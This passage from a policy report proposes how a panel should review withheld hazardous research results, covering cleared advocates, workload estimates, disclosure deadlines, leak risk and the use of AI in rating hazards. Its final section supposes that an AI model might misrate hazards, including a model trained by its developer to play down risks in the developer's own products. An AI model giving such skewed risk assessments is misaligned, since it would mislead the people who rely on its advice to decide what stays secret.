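The reply should be worded the same way whatever the panel finds. Otherwise a hostile government could send many narrow questions and learn the contents from differences between the answers. Broad categories and rough counts also protect against this, although they make it harder for the scientist to ask a good question.

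An appellant can't discuss details she hasn't seen, so someone with access has to do it for her. This report proposes a cleared advocate, a scientist or lawyer who reads each persistent item before its review and makes the best case for releasing some or all of it. The panel should pay the advocate and fix the term in advance, so that the holder can't replace an advocate for arguing effectively.

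The advocate could also find uses that the holder has missed, as GCHQ missed digital signatures. She might ask ten chemists what they would do with a cheaper way to make a certain family of compounds, without telling them that one exists. Some might guess that it does, so she would have to mix in questions about imaginary discoveries.

Automatic referral would cover the items that nobody asks about. The holder could renew a persistent item once on its own, and every later renewal would go to the panel. The panel would also receive a random sample of first renewals, perhaps 5 percent, so that the holder can't predict which of its decisions outsiders will read.

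A company's own policies, such as a ten-year secrecy period, shouldn't limit what the panel can decide. Similarly, ISOO's August 2026 notice provides that a term in an agency's classification guide doesn't bind ISCAP. The panel should also publish the reasoning behind each decision in general terms, so that holders can apply it to similar items.

### How much work the reviews would take

Suppose a register gains 40 persistent items a year and releases none. After ten years it holds 400. If each item comes up every two years, the panel has 200 reviews a year. At 60 staff hours each, the reviews would need about seven full-time staff, since they take 12,000 hours in total and one person works about 1,700 hours a year. The 60 hours would cover two specialists for three days each, plus 12 hours for the advocate and the written decision.

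Tests with open-weight models would add little to the staff workload. Testing each of the 400 items three times a year, at an hour of staff time per test, would take 1,200 hours a year, which is less than one additional full-time employee would work.

The workload would grow until releases matched new items, because items leave the register only when the panel releases them. If one review in ten ended in release, the register would level off at 800 items. The panel would then need 14 staff to do 400 reviews a year, and it would release 40 items, as many as were added. Routine renewal is expensive as well as unfair, because if the panel released items as rarely as US agencies lift patent secrecy orders, the register would approach 20,000 items before levelling off.

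The panel could save time by lengthening the interval after each renewal, from two years to four and then eight. It would then have only 80 reviews in the tenth year, enough work for three people. But if the triggers missed a change, it might go unnoticed for eight years, so the longer intervals make sense only for items that have passed several reproduction tests.

Software flaws need a different approach because there are too many to review individually. At 60 hours each, reviewing the 6,009 flaws that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic in about a year would take more than 200 people. Silvanovich reports that her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that any rule requiring negotiation with the maker is "quickly becoming unmanageable". Details of most flaws therefore have to be released on fixed dates without review, so that the panel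 has time for the few that could cause a catastrophe.

### Permanent withholding, hard deadlines or conditional release

Someone who favors permanent withholding could argue that if a hazard persists, a panel has nothing to reconsider, and each review is another chance to make a mistake that can't be undone. If each review had a 1 percent chance of wrongly releasing an item, ten reviews over 20 years would carry a risk of almost 10 percent. On this view, the benefits of an orderly review process don't justify that risk for a design that could kill millions.

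This is a good argument against letting one ordinary vote release such an item, and the panel could instead require unanimity or two votes a year apart. It is a weaker argument against holding reviews at all. Even if the full content stays secret for good, reviewers can find that the defensive findings are ready to publish or that too many people have access. Holders would also seek permanent status for items that don't deserve it, since it would save them all further work.

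Supporters of hard deadlines have the best evidence, because software makers fix most flaws before the deadline when they expect the flaws to be published. A fixed date also prevents disputes about when to publish.

Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still speeding up their repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). They also worried that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones. Project Zero is phasing in its 30-day limit until January 2028, which addresses only the first concern. Repair teams also have a growing number of flaws to fix. ITPro reported that VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

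A hard deadline for release also suits a nerve agent badly, because nobody can repair human biology the way a company repairs software.

Conditional release ties secrecy most closely to the reason for it, because the holder publishes when a defence works or when others already have the knowledge. The protein study shows that this can succeed. But the holder often decides whether the condition has been met, and may never check. Microsoft and its partners avoided this problem by building the defence themselves, while the Californian scientists who withheld a botulinum toxin's sequence kept the bacteria from the people who could have tested the antitoxin.

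Conditional release is the best general rule of the three, provided the decision has a hard deadline. The panel or the holder must decide on a known date whether the condition holds, and must name the test it used. Where a hazard fades or a maker can fix it, release can have a deadline too. Where a hazard persists, it is sometimes right to withhold the full content permanently, but this should result from repeated decisions and never from a label.

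### Objections to the design

**Each additional reviewer could leak an item**, through theft or carelessness. How much this matters depends on how many people already know about the item. Suppose 20 employees have seen a result and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent. Two outside reviewers who keep their access throughout would raise it to about 20 percent.

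The real probabilities are unknown, and a reviewer who reads 50 items could leak all of them. The panel should therefore divide the items among its members, who should read them on the holder's premises, on computers without a network connection. Reviews may reduce the overall risk if they make the holder remove people who no longer need access. In the example, cutting the number of employees with access from 20 to 15 would more than offset the risk added by the two reviewers.

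**A central register of dangerous results would be a target for intelligence services.** WannaCry used flaws leaked from the National Security Agency, but that leak was dangerous because it included working attacks. Hashes or review dates would not have helped the attackers. The register should therefore hold only hashes, dates and broad categories, while the write-ups are stored in separate, unconnected places. The reasons for secrecy should be kept with the write-ups, because they would show a thief which item to steal first.

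**The design is most likely to fail by allowing so many exceptions that the rule rarely applies.** After the US government published its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in 2017, the ACLU objected that not every flaw the government uses would go through it. The same year, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said that agencies disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they detected, CIO Dive reported. That rate is less reassuring if officials can keep the most valuable flaws out of the process.

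Exceptions can also make it hard to check whether a deadline was respected. Garrity pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time combined a 90-day limit, a 45-day wait after a fix, 14-day extensions and a general right to adjust deadlines. An outsider who saw that a flaw was still undisclosed after its deadline couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken its rule or used an exception.

Exceptions can stay rare, however. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists five in 12 years, all publicly recorded. An earlier Google count gave ten, but either figure is below one percent of the flaws the team reported. A register for AI results should publish each exception with its ground and an end date, and show the number of exceptions next to the number of items. If a holder needs more than a few exceptions a year, the rule is probably wrong and the panel should change it openly.

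**AI advice on hazards may be biased or wrong.** Holders will want to use AI models to judge how dangerous a result is, because few people have the expertise and each additional reader adds risk. But a model can be good at finding hazards and still misjudge their severity. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the Claude findings they reviewed as real flaws, but Garrity notes that Anthropic acknowledged Claude had rated flaws as more severe than human assessors did.

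If a model overrated hazards, too much would be kept secret, and outsiders couldn't see that this had happened. A model could also underrate hazards, for instance if its developer had trained it to play down risks in the developer's own products. A second model from another company would help only if the two make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

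The register makes such errors measurable. If every holder sealed the model's first rating, as Anthropic does, the panel could compare old ratings with what happened after release and learn how far to trust each model. The panel would learn little this way about items that stay secret, which matter most. For those, human specialists should write down their own rating before they see the model's, and a model's advice alone should never be enough to renew or end secrecy.
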